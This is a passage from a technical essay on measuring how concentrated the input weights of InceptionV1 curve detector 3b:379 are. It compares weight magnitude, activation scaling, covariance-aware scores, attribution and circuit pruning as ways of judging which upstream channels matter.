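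A Gini coefficient can mislead when it is compared with random kernels of the wrong size. The invented neuron's coefficient on plain norms was 0.25. Random 1 by 1 kernels average about 0.41, so the neuron looks less concentrated than they are. Random 5 by 5 kernels average about 0.08, so if the neuron has 5 by 5 kernels, it is far more concentrated than chance. The top ten channels' share of the summed norms supports the same conclusion, at 29% compared with the 5% expected from random 5 by 5 kernels.

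Other researchers have run into the problem of kernel size. Gavrikov and Keuper used random Gaussian kernels to set a threshold above which they called a layer's kernels random, though they measured the variety of the kernels' shapes rather than the inequality of their magnitudes. *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023) used the same measure on several kernel sizes but left out the threshold, because Gavrikov and Keuper had derived it only for 3 by 3 kernels.

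*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) makes a similar comparison, using the inverse of the participation ratio on the singular vectors of trained weight matrices. In that paper, the expected value for a random vector with $m$ entries is on the order of $1/m$, and a larger value is a sign of learned information. For Gaussian entries the value is about $3/m$, which is why the table gives a participation ratio of 85, a third of 256, for random 1 by 1 kernels.

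The independent-weight model doesn't quite fit 3b:379, because its expanded kernels on mixed3a are all mixtures of the same 32 bottleneck kernels, so the 25 numbers in each are not independent. If the weights on both sides of the bottleneck were random, each expanded kernel would behave roughly as if it had

$$\frac{25 \times 32}{25 + 32 + 1} \approx 14$$

independent weights, and the top ten channels would hold about 8% of the squared weight instead of 7%. That is a small correction, but a narrower bottleneck would need a larger one. With a single bottleneck channel, all the expanded kernels would have the same shape and differ only by one multiplier each, and the chance share would be the 23% of the 1 by 1 case. The pooling branches need similar care. The Distill researchers drew the weights of their neurons as if repeated over the whole pooling window, but each upstream channel has only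 one free weight, so the 1 by 1 baseline applies.

A Gaussian baseline is fairly easy to beat because trained weights often include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, and these can raise the top-ten share even if they fall in arbitrary channels. A stricter baseline would shuffle the neuron's own trained weights among the channels many times and recompute the share each time. If the real share is still much higher, the large weights must tend to occur together in the same kernels, as we would expect from the arcs of the early curve detectors.

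It might seem simpler to call a channel dominant when its weight is a statistical outlier. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use such a rule to trace connections in language models. They keep a connection between features of different layers only if it lies at least three standard deviations from the average, and they then run the model to check the explanations they derive from it. The trouble with using the rule here is that the strong channels themselves increase the standard deviation. If $m$ out of $N$ channels are equally strong and the rest equally weak, each strong channel lies

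$$z = \sqrt{\frac{N-m}{m}}$$

standard deviations above the mean, however large the gap between the two groups. For the invented neuron this is 4.96, so the rule finds all ten. With 25 strong channels out of 256 it is 3.04, and with 26 it falls to 2.97, at which point the rule finds none. The one or two dozen strong inputs expected for a curve detector come uncomfortably close to that limit.

### What a diagram leaves out

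Most readers judge the concentration of a curve detector's inputs from pictures, which have room for only a few kernels. *Visualizing Weights* illustrates channel 208 of mixed3b, a neuron that detects the absence of colour, with the five strongest of its 256 inputs in mixed3a. A second picture traces the neuron one layer further back and shows the top 18 of 192 channels. The interface that accompanies the Distill researchers' survey of these layers shows a neuron's 50 strongest inputs when the reader clicks on it. The researchers offered this as a check for readers worried about cherry-picking.

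Showing the top 50 channels is a good way to address the suspicion that someone chose only the best-looking kernels, but it is less useful for judging the tail. For the invented neuron, the 206 channels not shown would hold only 17% of the summed squares but 60% of the summed norms.

A sorted display also puts some inputs at the top even when none of them stands out. Among 256 random 5 by 5 kernels, the ten largest have norms about 30% above the average, and among random 1 by 1 kernels, the ten largest have norms about three times the average. A viewer with nothing to compare them with would take either set for the neuron's main inputs.

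A measure calculated from only the displayed weights can't show how concentrated the weights are across all channels. For the high-low frequency detectors, *Visualizing Weights* lists the five neurons that contribute most to the component that responds to smooth areas, with weights of 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. Their participation ratio is almost exactly five, the maximum for five numbers, because the weights are nearly equal. The ratio doesn't account for the sixth weight, which might have been 0.33 or 0.03.

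Pictures of the largest weights also encourage readers to assume that larger weights matter more. According to a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of language models, a trained transformer had both helpful and harmful weights at every magnitude. A reader who looked only at the largest weights could therefore miss some important ones. This may not hold for curve detectors, since transformers differ from early vision layers in many ways, but pictures of the strongest connections can't show whether it does.

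### What a complete measurement would include

There seems to be no published figure for the share of 3b:379's input weight that comes from its strongest channels. Any such figure should specify the pair of layers, because the neuron's inputs could plausibly be the 32 channels in the bottleneck, the 256 in mixed3a or the 192 in conv2d2. Ten channels are nearly a third of the bottleneck but only 4% of mixed3a.

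One can read the bottleneck weights directly, but the figures for mixed3a and conv2d2 depend on expanded weights, which can hide an influence completely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of channel 345 of mixed3b, which detects boundaries between fine and smooth texture in either direction. High-low frequency detectors of both directions excite it. A fine-texture channel two layers back excites some of these detectors and inhibits others at the same position, so its positive and negative effects cancel when one multiplies the weights. The fine-texture channel's expanded norm is then close to zero, although it strongly affects the boundary detector for both directions. Since the full curve detectors also combine inputs that partly oppose each other, a small expanded norm on conv2d2 would be weak evidence that a channel is irrelevant.

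Reporting the top-ten share and the participation ratio for both norms and squared norms would show how much the answer depends on squaring. A plot of all 256 sorted norms would be better still, because readers could compute every measure in this section from it. The random baseline should have the same number of channels, kernel size and bottleneck as the real layer, and the shuffled version would also be worth adding.

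The measurements should cover all ten curve detectors, because the four with the cleanest weights could easily have the most concentrated inputs too. The other neurons in the 5 by 5 branch make a useful comparison, since they take input from the same bottleneck through kernels of the same size. If the texture and colour neurons among them had equally concentrated inputs, the main cause would have to be something the whole branch shares rather than the geometry of curves.

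## When a large weight does not mean a large influence

A weight is the change in a neuron's input for each extra unit of activity in an upstream channel. Even a complete table of the weights into 3b:379 therefore would not show how active each channel usually is or which channels are active together. Expanded weights also ignore the ReLU in the bottleneck. These omissions can move a channel up or down the ranking, and most ways of correcting for them involve running images through the network.

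### The same network with different weights

ReLU preserves positive factors. For any $\alpha > 0$,

$$\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha \max(0, z)$$

Multiplying all the incoming weights and the bias of one mixed3a channel by 10, and dividing all its outgoing weights by 10, leaves the network's output unchanged for every image. The channel fires ten times as strongly, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) calls this neuron-wise rescaling. In InceptionV1, the outgoing weights that must be divided include the connections into all four branches of mixed3b. The symmetry holds despite the branching, and *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) uses it for branched ReLU networks and notes that its results extend to networks with pooling.

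Rescaling changes the measured concentration. The invented neuron has ten upstream channels of norm 10 and 246 of norm 1, so each strong channel holds 8% of the squared weight. If someone rescales one of them by a factor of 10, its norm falls to 1 and its share to 0.09%. If they rescale all ten this way, the neuron has even weights but responds to every image exactly as before. Rescaling could also turn even weights into weights with a single dominant channel. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term "scale orbit" for the set of all weight settings that rescaling can reach. Concentration can vary widely within one orbit, so it isn't a property of the function the network computes.

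Expanded weights solve part of this problem. If a bottleneck channel's incoming weights grow tenfold and its outgoing weights shrink tenfold, their product stays the same. The expanded weights from mixed3a to 3b:379 therefore don't depend on the scale of the 32 bottleneck channels, although a ranking of those channels would. The expanded weights still depend on the scale of the 256 mixed3a channels.

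The usual remedy is to multiply each channel's weight by the typical size of its activation:

$$s_c = n_c \sqrt{E[a_c^2]}$$

Here $n_c$ is the kernel norm and the square root is the channel's root-mean-square activation over many images. A rescaling that divides the kernel norm by 10 multiplies the activation by 10, so the score stays the same.

*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a score of this kind, called Wanda, for deciding which weights to delete. Its motivating example is a neuron with two inputs, where the input with the smaller weight has far larger activations. If the weights are 1 and 0.1 and the activations are typically 1 and 50, the second input contributes five times as much as the first, but a ranking by weight would delete it. *Fast and Effective Weight Update for Pruned Large Language Models* (2024)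 gets the same ranking by multiplying the weights by the activation norms, dividing the inputs by those norms, and then ranking by plain magnitude. Activation-scaled weights are therefore the ordinary weights of an equivalent network in which every channel has the same typical activity. *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances* (2026) describes plain magnitude in geometric terms, as a correct measure of distance in the wrong metric.

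Scaling weights by their input activations can make a large practical difference when judging which ones matter. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA, a family of language models. The version with 7 billion parameters averaged 60.0% on seven tasks before pruning. Deleting the weights with the smallest magnitudes lowered the average to 46.9%, while deleting those with the lowest activation-scaled scores lowered it to 54.2%. But large language models are an extreme case because a few of their features are about 100 times larger than the rest. The difference may be much smaller in an image classifier.

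The score can also overstate a channel's influence on what a neuron detects. ReLU activations are never negative, so a channel can have a large root-mean-square activation because it is always on. If its activation is 50 on every image, it adds the same amount every time and acts as a second bias. Replacing the root-mean-square activation with the standard deviation removes this constant part.

Early curve detectors might fire weakly, in which case 3b:379 would need large weights just to receive an ordinary amount of input from them. This difference in scale could exaggerate how far their weights exceed those of, say, a texture channel. It can't explain the pattern of the weights, because rescaling multiplies all of a channel's outgoing weights by the same positive factor. That can't make the channel excite one curve detector and inhibit another, or create an arc in a kernel.

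Dividing a channel's weight to 3b:379 by the norm of all its weights into mixed3b gives a partial check that needs no images, because the division cancels the channel's scale. The result measures how far the channel specializes in this neuron, so a channel with large weights to many neurons would score lower. The ratio is therefore useful as an additional check but is a poor measure of influence.

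Training may restrict scale more than the algebra does. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits. They measured each hidden neuron's importance by removing neurons in many combinations, then compared it with the average size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. In networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, there was almost no correlation when training didn't penalize large weights, but a high correlation when it did, especially with the L1 penalty, which acts on the absolute size of each weight.

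Dixit and colleagues suggest that weight size indicates little about influence in a network that is barely large enough, because every neuron contributes. The scale of the weights may also matter. Among the rescalings of a neuron's weights that leave the network's output unchanged, a penalty on squared weights favours the one that gives the incoming and outgoing weights equal norms. Training without a penalty does not have this effect. The experiment by Dixit and colleagues tested whole neurons in very small networks, not single connections in a vision model, but it suggests that how reliably weight size indicates influence depends on how the network was trained.

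### Small weights that act together

Activation scaling treats each channel separately. The variance of a neuron's input also depends on how the channels vary together:

$$\mathrm{Var}(z) = \sum_c \sum_{c'} w_c\, w_{c'}\, \mathrm{Cov}(a_c, a_{c'})$$

For simplicity, each channel has a single weight here. The terms with $c = c'$ are the squares of the activation-scaled weights, where each weight is scaled by the standard deviation of its channel's activation. A neuron with 256 input channels has 256 such terms and 65,280 others, so the others can add up to more even if each is tiny.

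Consider one channel with a weight of 1 and 240 channels with a weight of 0.05, all with activations of variance 1. The large channel contributes a standard deviation of 1 and holds 62.5% of the squared weight. If the small channels are independent, their combined standard deviation is $0.05 \times \sqrt{240} \approx 0.77$, somewhat less than the large channel's. If they are perfectly correlated, it is $0.05 \times 240 = 12$. For any common correlation $\rho$ between them, it is

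$$\sqrt{0.6\,(1 + 239\rho)}$$

| Correlation between small channels | Their combined standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 12 |

The small channels together have as much influence as the large one when the correlation between them is about 0.003. That is too weak to see in a plot of any two channels, and many pairs of channels in a vision model probably exceed it, if only because a high-contrast image patch excites many units at once.

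This example assumes that all the small weights have the same sign. If half are positive and half negative, shared activity cancels, and a correlation of 0.1 reduces the combined standard deviation from 0.77 to 0.73. The small weights therefore have a large combined influence only when their signs match the pattern of correlations. Accidental weights would be unlikely to match it well, but training could produce a match if the small weights had a function.

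Correlation can also make large weights less important than they look. An early curve detector and its opposite both respond to an edge at the right angle, so their activities probably rise and fall together on many photographs. If each activity has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and their weights to a full curve detector are 1 and −0.5, then together they contribute a variance of $1 + 0.25 - 0.8 = 0.45$, while their separate contributions add up to 1.25.

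Turner, Wu and Batson found a more extreme case in the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). One feature of the model fires on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from inputs that encode position in the text. Position reaches the feature by two routes. Plotting one against the other gives a slope of −0.993, so they almost cancel and leave a roughly constant input. Someone who read only the largest weights would conclude that the feature depends on position.

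In a convolutional network, activity can also be correlated across positions within a kernel. Suppose an early curve detector has weights of 1 at five points along an arc. The kernel norm is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$, which is the standard deviation of the channel's contribution if its activity at the five points is independent with variance 1. A real curve tends to excite the detector at several of these points together, and if the activity were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 5. The kernel norm may therefore understate the early curve detector's contribution, so correlation can support the view that a few channels dominate as well as the view that the long tail matters.

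One way to include the covariances and still have one number per channel is to use the share

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_c a_c,\; z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

These shares add up to 1 across all channels, and a channel whose contribution tends to oppose the total gets a negative share. In the example with 240 small channels, a correlation of 0.1 among them gives the large channel a share of 6.3%, about a tenth of its share of the squared weight. The calculation for the full 5 by 5 kernels of 3b:379 involves 6,400 inputs and about 20 million distinct covariances, which an ordinary computer can handle.

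Pruning research has gone further in this direction. As *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) sets out, magnitude pruning minimizes the total squared weight that it deletes, and Wanda multiplies each squared weight by the input's mean squared activation. A third method, SparseGPT, tries to minimize the change in the layer's output, which brings in the relations between inputs. It scores a weight by

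$$\frac{w_c^2}{\big[(X^\top X)^{-1}\big]_{cc}}$$

where each row of $X$ holds the input activations for one example. (The full method also adds a small constant to the diagonal before inverting the matrix.) Sun and colleagues showed that keeping only the diagonal of $X^\top X$ reduces this to the square of their own score. The full version gives a low score to a channel whose activity the other channels can predict. For two inputs of equal size with a correlation of 0.9, where activity is measured around zero, the score of each falls to 19% of its diagonal value, because the other could largely replace it if one adjusted its weight.

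In language models, ignoring correlations between inputs, as Wanda does, seems to make little difference to accuracy. After each method had deleted half the weights, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 54.9% accuracy across tasks with SparseGPT and 54.2% with Wanda, and the 65-billion-parameter version did slightly better with Wanda. The results were this close even though SparseGPT also adjusts the weights it keeps. But average accuracy could stay about the same while the inputs to one neuron changed a good deal.

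### When expanded weights cancel

Expanded weights fail most clearly for 3b:345, the boundary detector whose excitation and inhibition from fine texture cancel when one multiplies the weights.

A small model shows what goes wrong. Let $l$ and $r$ be the amounts of fine texture on the left and right. One high-low frequency detector computes $\max(0, l - r)$, another computes $\max(0, r - l)$, and the boundary detector adds them:

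$$\max(0, l - r) + \max(0, r - l) = |l - r|$$

The boundary detector's response is 1 when there is fine texture on one side only and 0 when both sides are the same. The expanded weight from $l$ is the sum of the products of the weights along each path, which is $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$. The expanded weight from $r$ is also 0. Judging by these weights, the detector would seem to ignore fine texture, even though it responds only to fine texture.

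*Visualizing Weights* reports a case in which the fine-texture input is channel 89 of conv2d2. The relevant ReLU is in mixed3a, so the example shows the danger of expanding across a whole layer.

The same algebra applies to complex Gabors, which add the outputs of opposite edge filters. In the ideal case, the expanded weights from the pixels to a complex Gabor are exactly zero. Since curve detectors get much of their information through such units, multiplying the weights all the way back to the image could make a working curve detector appear to respond to almost nothing in the image.

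Reading the connection from mixed3a to 3b:379 skips only the ReLU in the bottleneck. On a particular image, the effective weight is

$$\hat W_{k,c}(i,j) = \sum_{m=1}^{32} V_{k,m}(i,j)\, g_m(x+i,\,y+j)\, U_{m,c}$$

where $g_m$ is 1 at positions where bottleneck channel $m$ is active and 0 where it is silent. The expanded weights assume that all these gates are open. With 32 channels and 25 positions, there are 800 gates, and different images open different ones.

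Because of closed gates, the expanded weight can understate or overstate a channel's influence. If a mixed3a channel reaches the neuron through two bottleneck channels with weight products of 3 and −3, its expanded weight is zero, but its effective weight is 3 wherever only the first gate is open. If it instead has an expanded weight of 3 that comes entirely through one bottleneck channel, and that channel is active at one position in twenty, its effective weight is usually zero.

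The large expanded weights of 3b:379 are probably not seriously wrong. They form arcs that rotate with the detectors' orientations, and the neuron responds to drawn corners roughly as expected from those arcs. If closed gates badly distorted the strongest connections, they would have disrupted both patterns. Small expanded weights are less reliable, because a small total can be the sum of two large products with opposite signs.

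*Visualizing Weights* suggests several remedies, all of which use gradients through the real network. One can find the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, take the gradient for a particular example, or factor the gradients from many examples into a few typical cases. Averaging the gradient over images would not work for the boundary detector. In the small model, the gradient with respect to $l$ is 1 when the left side has more fine texture and −1 when the right side does, so if both arrangements are equally common, the average is zero again. Averaging the gradient's absolute value or square avoids the cancellation. Factoring should do better, since it could recover the two cases separately.

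### Attribution on one image

Many of the images that excite 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. A high activation on a clock doesn't show whether the neuron is responding to the curve of the rim or to something else about clocks. To find out, the Distill researchers visualized the attribution, which is the product of each mixed3a activation and its weight. They used absolute values, so the visualization included both features that excited the neuron and features that inhibited it.

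Attribution is exact for one linear step. If $z = b + \sum_c w_c a_c$, the attributions add up to $z - b$, and removing channel $c$ changes $z$ by exactly $w_c a_c$, regardless of the other channels' activations. For 3b:379, the inputs to that step are the 32 bottleneck channels. Attribution to mixed3a through the expanded weights has the same error as those weights, but using the effective weights $\hat W$ for the given image avoids it. Attributions to mixed3a then add up exactly to the neuron's pre-activation, apart from its own bias and the biases of the active bottleneck channels.

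The contributions are exact only up to the neuron's own ReLU. Suppose two channels each contribute 10 and the bias is −15. The pre-activation is 5, and removing either channel lowers it to −5, so the output falls from 5 to 0. Tested alone, each channel accounts for the whole output, so the two effects add up to twice the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) notes that the usual methods estimate the effect of changing each connection individually, and proposes changing several at once.

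Attribution improves on activation scaling mainly in how it treats rare inputs. For example, two channels might each have a weight of 1. The first fires with an activation of 5 at half of all positions, and the second fires with an activation of 30 at one position in a thousand. Their root-mean-square activations are 3.5 and 0.95, so activation scaling ranks the first channel almost four times as high. But where the second channel fires, it contributes six times as much as the first does where it fires. Since clear curves are rare in photographs, a channel that matters for them could easily look unimportant in an average over the whole dataset.

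A compromise is to average attribution over the images where the downstream neuron is active. An article on tracing circuits in the Transformer Circuits Thread does this for features in a language model, in two versions:

$$w_c\, E\big[\mathbf 1(a_k > 0)\, a_c\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_c\, \frac{E[a_k\, a_c]}{E[a_k]}$$

The first measure gives equal weight to every image where neuron $k$ fires, and the second gives more weight to those where it fires strongly. The second resembles the contribution-to-expected-value measure that the Distill researchers applied to 3b:379.

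The language-model researchers needed this correction because features that never fire together can still have large weights between them. One feature that promotes the names of games had many strong connections to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by the second version filtered out many of these and left connections that were easier to interpret. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding such weights was their main reason for studying attribution on single examples. The same can happen in a vision model. If a channel with a large positive weight to 3b:379 fires only on images where other inputs hold the neuron far below its threshold, the weight does not affect the neuron's output.

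The second version also gave high ranks to many extremely small weights, which the researchers counted as a limitation. Some of these ranks may be correct, because a small weight multiplied by a large activation really does contribute to the sum. But a channel that is active nearly all the time would also rank high, even if its activity has nothing to do with curves.

Weight rankings and attribution sometimes agree. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared them for a language model on the prompt "The team completed all" and found a connection from an early feature in both the weight-based graph and the input-based one. For another feature, the words with the strongest weights included "Penh" and "Gaulle" and had nothing to do with its behaviour. Weights did identify the upstream feature that made it fire, because the connection between the two had an extremely large weight.

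### Inhibition and silent channels

Averaging over active images undervalues inhibition, which is its most serious weakness for curve detectors. Neuron 3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases, so these averages leave out the other 89%, and inhibition may be keeping the neuron silent in many of those. Suppose the bias and all other inputs add up to 2 and an opposing early curve detector contributes −3. The pre-activation is −1, so the neuron is silent and the image adds nothing to either average. Without the opposing detector, the activation would have been 2.

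The Transformer Circuits Thread note on the tiny language model deals with this by calculating what the feature's activation would have been without the connection. For a ReLU neuron, the corresponding calculation is

$$\Delta_c = \max(0, z) - \max(0,\, z - w_c a_c)$$

In the example, this gives $0 - 2 = -2$. The calculation covers cases where removing a connection switches the neuron on or off, which a gradient at the current activation would miss.

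Comparing two images can also reveal inhibition. Suppose a matching early curve detector has an activation of 1 on the preferred curve and 0.6 on a straight line, while an opposing one has an activation of 0.3 on the curve and 0.6 on the line. Their weights to the full detector are 1 and −0.5. On the curve alone, the opposing detector's attribution is −0.15, which makes it look like a small hindrance. But when the image changes from the line to the curve, the input from the matching detector rises by 0.4, and the input from the opposing detector rises by 0.15 because its inhibition weakens. The opposing detector therefore accounts for more than a quarter of the full detector's preference for the curve over the line, despite its negative attribution.

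The quickest way to do this for a whole network is to multiply the difference between the two activations by a gradient. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* explains that this method scores all connections in a single backward pass, while replacing each connection's activation and rerunning the network takes one run per connection. There is little need for the gradient method when studying one curve detector with 256 upstream channels.

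The four basic measures leave out different information. In the table, $w_c$ is the weight from upstream channel $c$, and $a_k$ is the activation of the neuron under study.

| Measure | Formula | Does rescaling channel $c$ change it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | $w_c$ | Yes | Ignores how active the channel is |
| Activation-scaled weight | $\lvert w_c\rvert \sqrt{E[a_c^2]}$ | No | Ignores correlations and undervalues rare inputs |
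| Attribution | $w_c\, a_c$ | No | Covers one image and gives zero for silent channels |
| Gradient | $\partial a_k / \partial a_c$ | Yes | Describes only small changes and is zero when the neuron is silent |

Unlike attribution, a gradient can show that a silent channel would have an effect if it became active. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a form of attribution. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds circuits for an image-generating model from such products, in which the weight partly depends on the image.

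Researchers often rank channels by the absolute value of their attribution. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) warns that this can select connections whose effects oppose each other. In its experiments, removing the top-ranked connections still did more damage than the average control in 16 of 18 conditions, so the ranking was informative.

The circuit-tracing article in the Transformer Circuits Thread tested influence scores more directly, by removing upstream features and measuring how much downstream features changed. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.72. The scores included indirect paths through other features, and in a related test on the model's output, they predicted the effects of removal significantly better than direct attribution did. With a correlation of 0.72, attribution is a good guide to which connections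 to test, but it isn't accurate enough to replace testing them.

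## What happens when the weak connections are removed

The most direct way to find out what a neuron's many small weights do is to remove them. A researcher keeps the neuron's strongest connections, sets the others to zero, runs the same images through the network and compares the neuron's responses before and after. The researcher must not retrain the network in between, because training could change the remaining weights to compensate, and the later responses would then come from a new detector.

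Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ran this test on hundreds of neurons in several image classifiers. They pruned every layer between the image and the neuron, not only the last set of connections. Let $\theta$ be the network's kernels, $\bar\theta$ a copy in which most kernels are zero, and $f$ the neuron's response. They wanted the copy that minimizes

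$$\sum_{i} \big|f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i)\big|$$

over a set of images $x_i$, with at most $\kappa$ kernels left and each of those unchanged. Nobody can try every subset. Even choosing 20 channels out of 256 allows more than $10^{29}$ combinations. The researchers therefore gave each kernel a score and kept the $\kappa$ kernels with the highest scores.

### How to score a kernel

The simplest score is the average size of the kernel's $d$ weights:

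$$S_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|$$

SNIP, which comes from research on shrinking networks, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the response with respect to that weight:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i,j} \left|w_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}\right|$$

This estimates how much $f$ would change if the weight were zero. ActGrad makes the same estimate from the kernel's output $a_{xy}$ at each of the $HW$ positions in its activation map:

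$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y}\left|a_{xy}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{xy}}\right|$$

For $f$, Hamblin and colleagues used the sum of the neuron's absolute activations over the whole image. Before the ReLU, the neuron adds up the outputs of the kernels that feed it directly, so each gradient for these kernels is 1 or −1. The ActGrad score of each of these kernels is therefore the average absolute size of its contribution, which is its attribution averaged over images. In earlier layers, the gradient also reflects how much of a kernel's output reaches the neuron.

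Both gradient scores estimate the effect of removing one kernel from an intact network, but pruning removes thousands. A variant of SNIP called FORCE is designed to correct for this by pruning in steps and recalculating the scores after each one. Hamblin and colleagues used ten steps.

### Gradients beat weight size

The researchers tested AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet, and a version of AlexNet trained to have fewer connections. From each network they took 60 filters, spread evenly from the third convolutional layer to the last. They calculated the scores on 2,000 images, two per class, and pruned each filter's circuit to 13 sizes, from 99% of the relevant kernels down to 0.1%. A kernel was relevant if its output could reach the filter. They measured success by the absolute Pearson correlation between the filter's responses before and after pruning.

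ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE performed about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. In every network, all three preserved the responses better than weight magnitude did. This is limited evidence against reading the weights of 3b:379. When one prunes several layers together, a large early kernel may mainly affect other neurons, and its magnitude doesn't show that. This problem doesn't arise for the 256 channels just before a curve detector, because the calculation covers only their connections to that one neuron. Magnitude can still be misleading there, because the channels may differ in how active they are and how they vary together.

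Filters also differed widely around the median. Hamblin and colleagues then pruned circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version with fewer connections, every filter's correlation stayed above 0.99 with half of the relevant kernels removed. Results varied more in smaller circuits, where a few filters held up with only 0.1% of their kernels while others degraded early. We therefore can't use one neuron to infer how concentrated another's connections are.

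The version with fewer connections is an ordinary AlexNet fine-tuned for 50 epochs with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 56.55% to 53.03%. By the paper's threshold, all the kernels in the first layer remained, 82% in the second, and between 54% and 63% in the other three. Weight magnitude still performed worse than the gradient scores, even though training had already removed many kernels that the classifier could do without. A kernel that matters to the classifier may still be irrelevant to a particular filter.

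The smallest circuits often failed because they no longer had any path from the image to the filter. This was true of 81% of the ActGrad circuits in this network at 0.1% of the kernels, compared with 6% at 1%. The researchers counted a disconnected circuit as having a correlation of zero, so the filters whose circuits still worked at the smallest size were exceptions.

One of the best examples is filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer (conv3:56). Hamblin and colleagues approximated it with 13 of its 12,864 preceding kernels, few enough to draw in a single diagram. The thickest connections showed that the filter checks for a magenta dot on the middle right of its field of view, although its feature visualization looked far more complex. But a coloured dot is easy to detect, whereas a curve detector probably needs one or two dozen strong channels in the last step alone, so 13 kernels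 across all layers would hardly be enough.

### Separate subcircuits for separate arcs

The study's closest counterpart to a curve detector is conv4:53, a filter in AlexNet that responds to concentric circles. Hamblin and colleagues drew 90-degree arcs of many radii and rotations and recorded the filter's response to each. They then chose an arc that excited it strongly, scored the kernels on that image alone and pruned the ones with low scores.

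The resulting subcircuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at the chosen rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. Pruning for an arc at a second rotation produced a subcircuit that responded to that rotation but not to the first. The two subcircuits shared fewer than a tenth of their combined kernels. This fits the account of curve detectors as assemblies of oriented parts, because each stretch of the circle seems to reach the filter through mostly separate kernels.

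Right-angle corners inhibited the filter at every size and rotation tested. Subcircuits for differently rotated corners again shared few kernels, but a subcircuit for one corner also preserved the inhibition for the same corner turned by 90 degrees. The researchers suspect this comes from convolution, since two line detectors that respond to a corner's edges will also respond when one edge has shifted to form the rotated corner.

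Pruning for a single image can remove inhibition that the neuron needs for other images. If a channel suppresses the response to corners but is inactive on the chosen arc, removing it would leave the response to the arc unchanged, but the neuron might also respond to corners. A small subcircuit for a strong curve would therefore be poor evidence that 3b:379 doesn't need its other inputs.

Hamblin and colleagues also checked whether image-by-image pruning finds arbitrary differences. Another filter, conv5:9, responds to both terriers and metal cylinders, so they extracted a separate subcircuit for each kind of image. As the subcircuits were made smaller, each preserved the filter's responses to its own kind of image at sizes where it no longer preserved responses to the other kind. When the researchers instead split the mixed images at random into two halves, the two subcircuits behaved alike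 and overlapped heavily, which showed that the earlier differences came from the images' content.

### What a high correlation can hide

Correlation ignores the scale and offset of a response. For any constants $\alpha \neq 0$ and $\beta$,

$$\big|\mathrm{corr}(z,\ \alpha z + \beta)\big| = 1$$

A pruned neuron with a tenth of its original response would still get a perfect correlation score. So would one with an inverted response, because Hamblin and colleagues took the absolute value of the correlation. A constant offset doesn't change the score either, though it matters a good deal to a neuron with a threshold. The pre-activation of 3b:379, for example, averages about −200. If pruning added 300 to it everywhere, the neuron would fire far more often, but the correlation measured before the ReLU would still be 1.

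A high correlation can also hide failures on rare images. Suppose 1,998 ordinary images give responses with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and two images with clear curves each give a response of 8. If pruning halves the two large responses and leaves the rest unchanged, the correlation is 0.993. If it instead reduces those two responses to zero, the neuron no longer responds to clear curves, but the correlation is still 0.97.

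Neither problem means that the pruned circuits in the study failed in these ways. Hamblin and colleagues chose correlation because a correlated response can be rescaled to recover the original. Correlation is a reasonable measure of what information the circuit preserves, but it is less suitable for deciding whether the pruned neuron could replace the original in the network.

### Zero is not the same as average

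Setting a channel to zero removes its variation across images and also the constant amount it usually adds. After a ReLU, a channel's average activation is positive unless the channel is always zero, so deletion nearly always shifts the neuron's input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for this reason and lists several alternatives, including the channel's average activation and its activation on another input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that zeros may put the network into a state that never occurred in training.

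The difference is easy to calculate for a single linear step. Let $T$ be the total contribution of the tail on a given image. Replacing it by each of three values produces these errors:

| Replacement for the tail | Expected squared error in the neuron's input |
|---|---|
| Zero | $\mathrm{Var}(T) + (E[T])^2$ |
| Its average | $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ |
| Its value on another random image | $2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)$ |

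In the earlier example, 240 independent small channels with weights of 0.05 had a combined standard deviation of 0.77. If each channel has an average activation of 1, their total contribution averages 12. Deleting them lowers the input by about 12 on every image, which could silence the neuron. Replacing them with their averages causes a typical error of only 0.77. A researcher who set the channels to zero might conclude that the neuron needs all 240, when adding 12 to its bias would work nearly as well.

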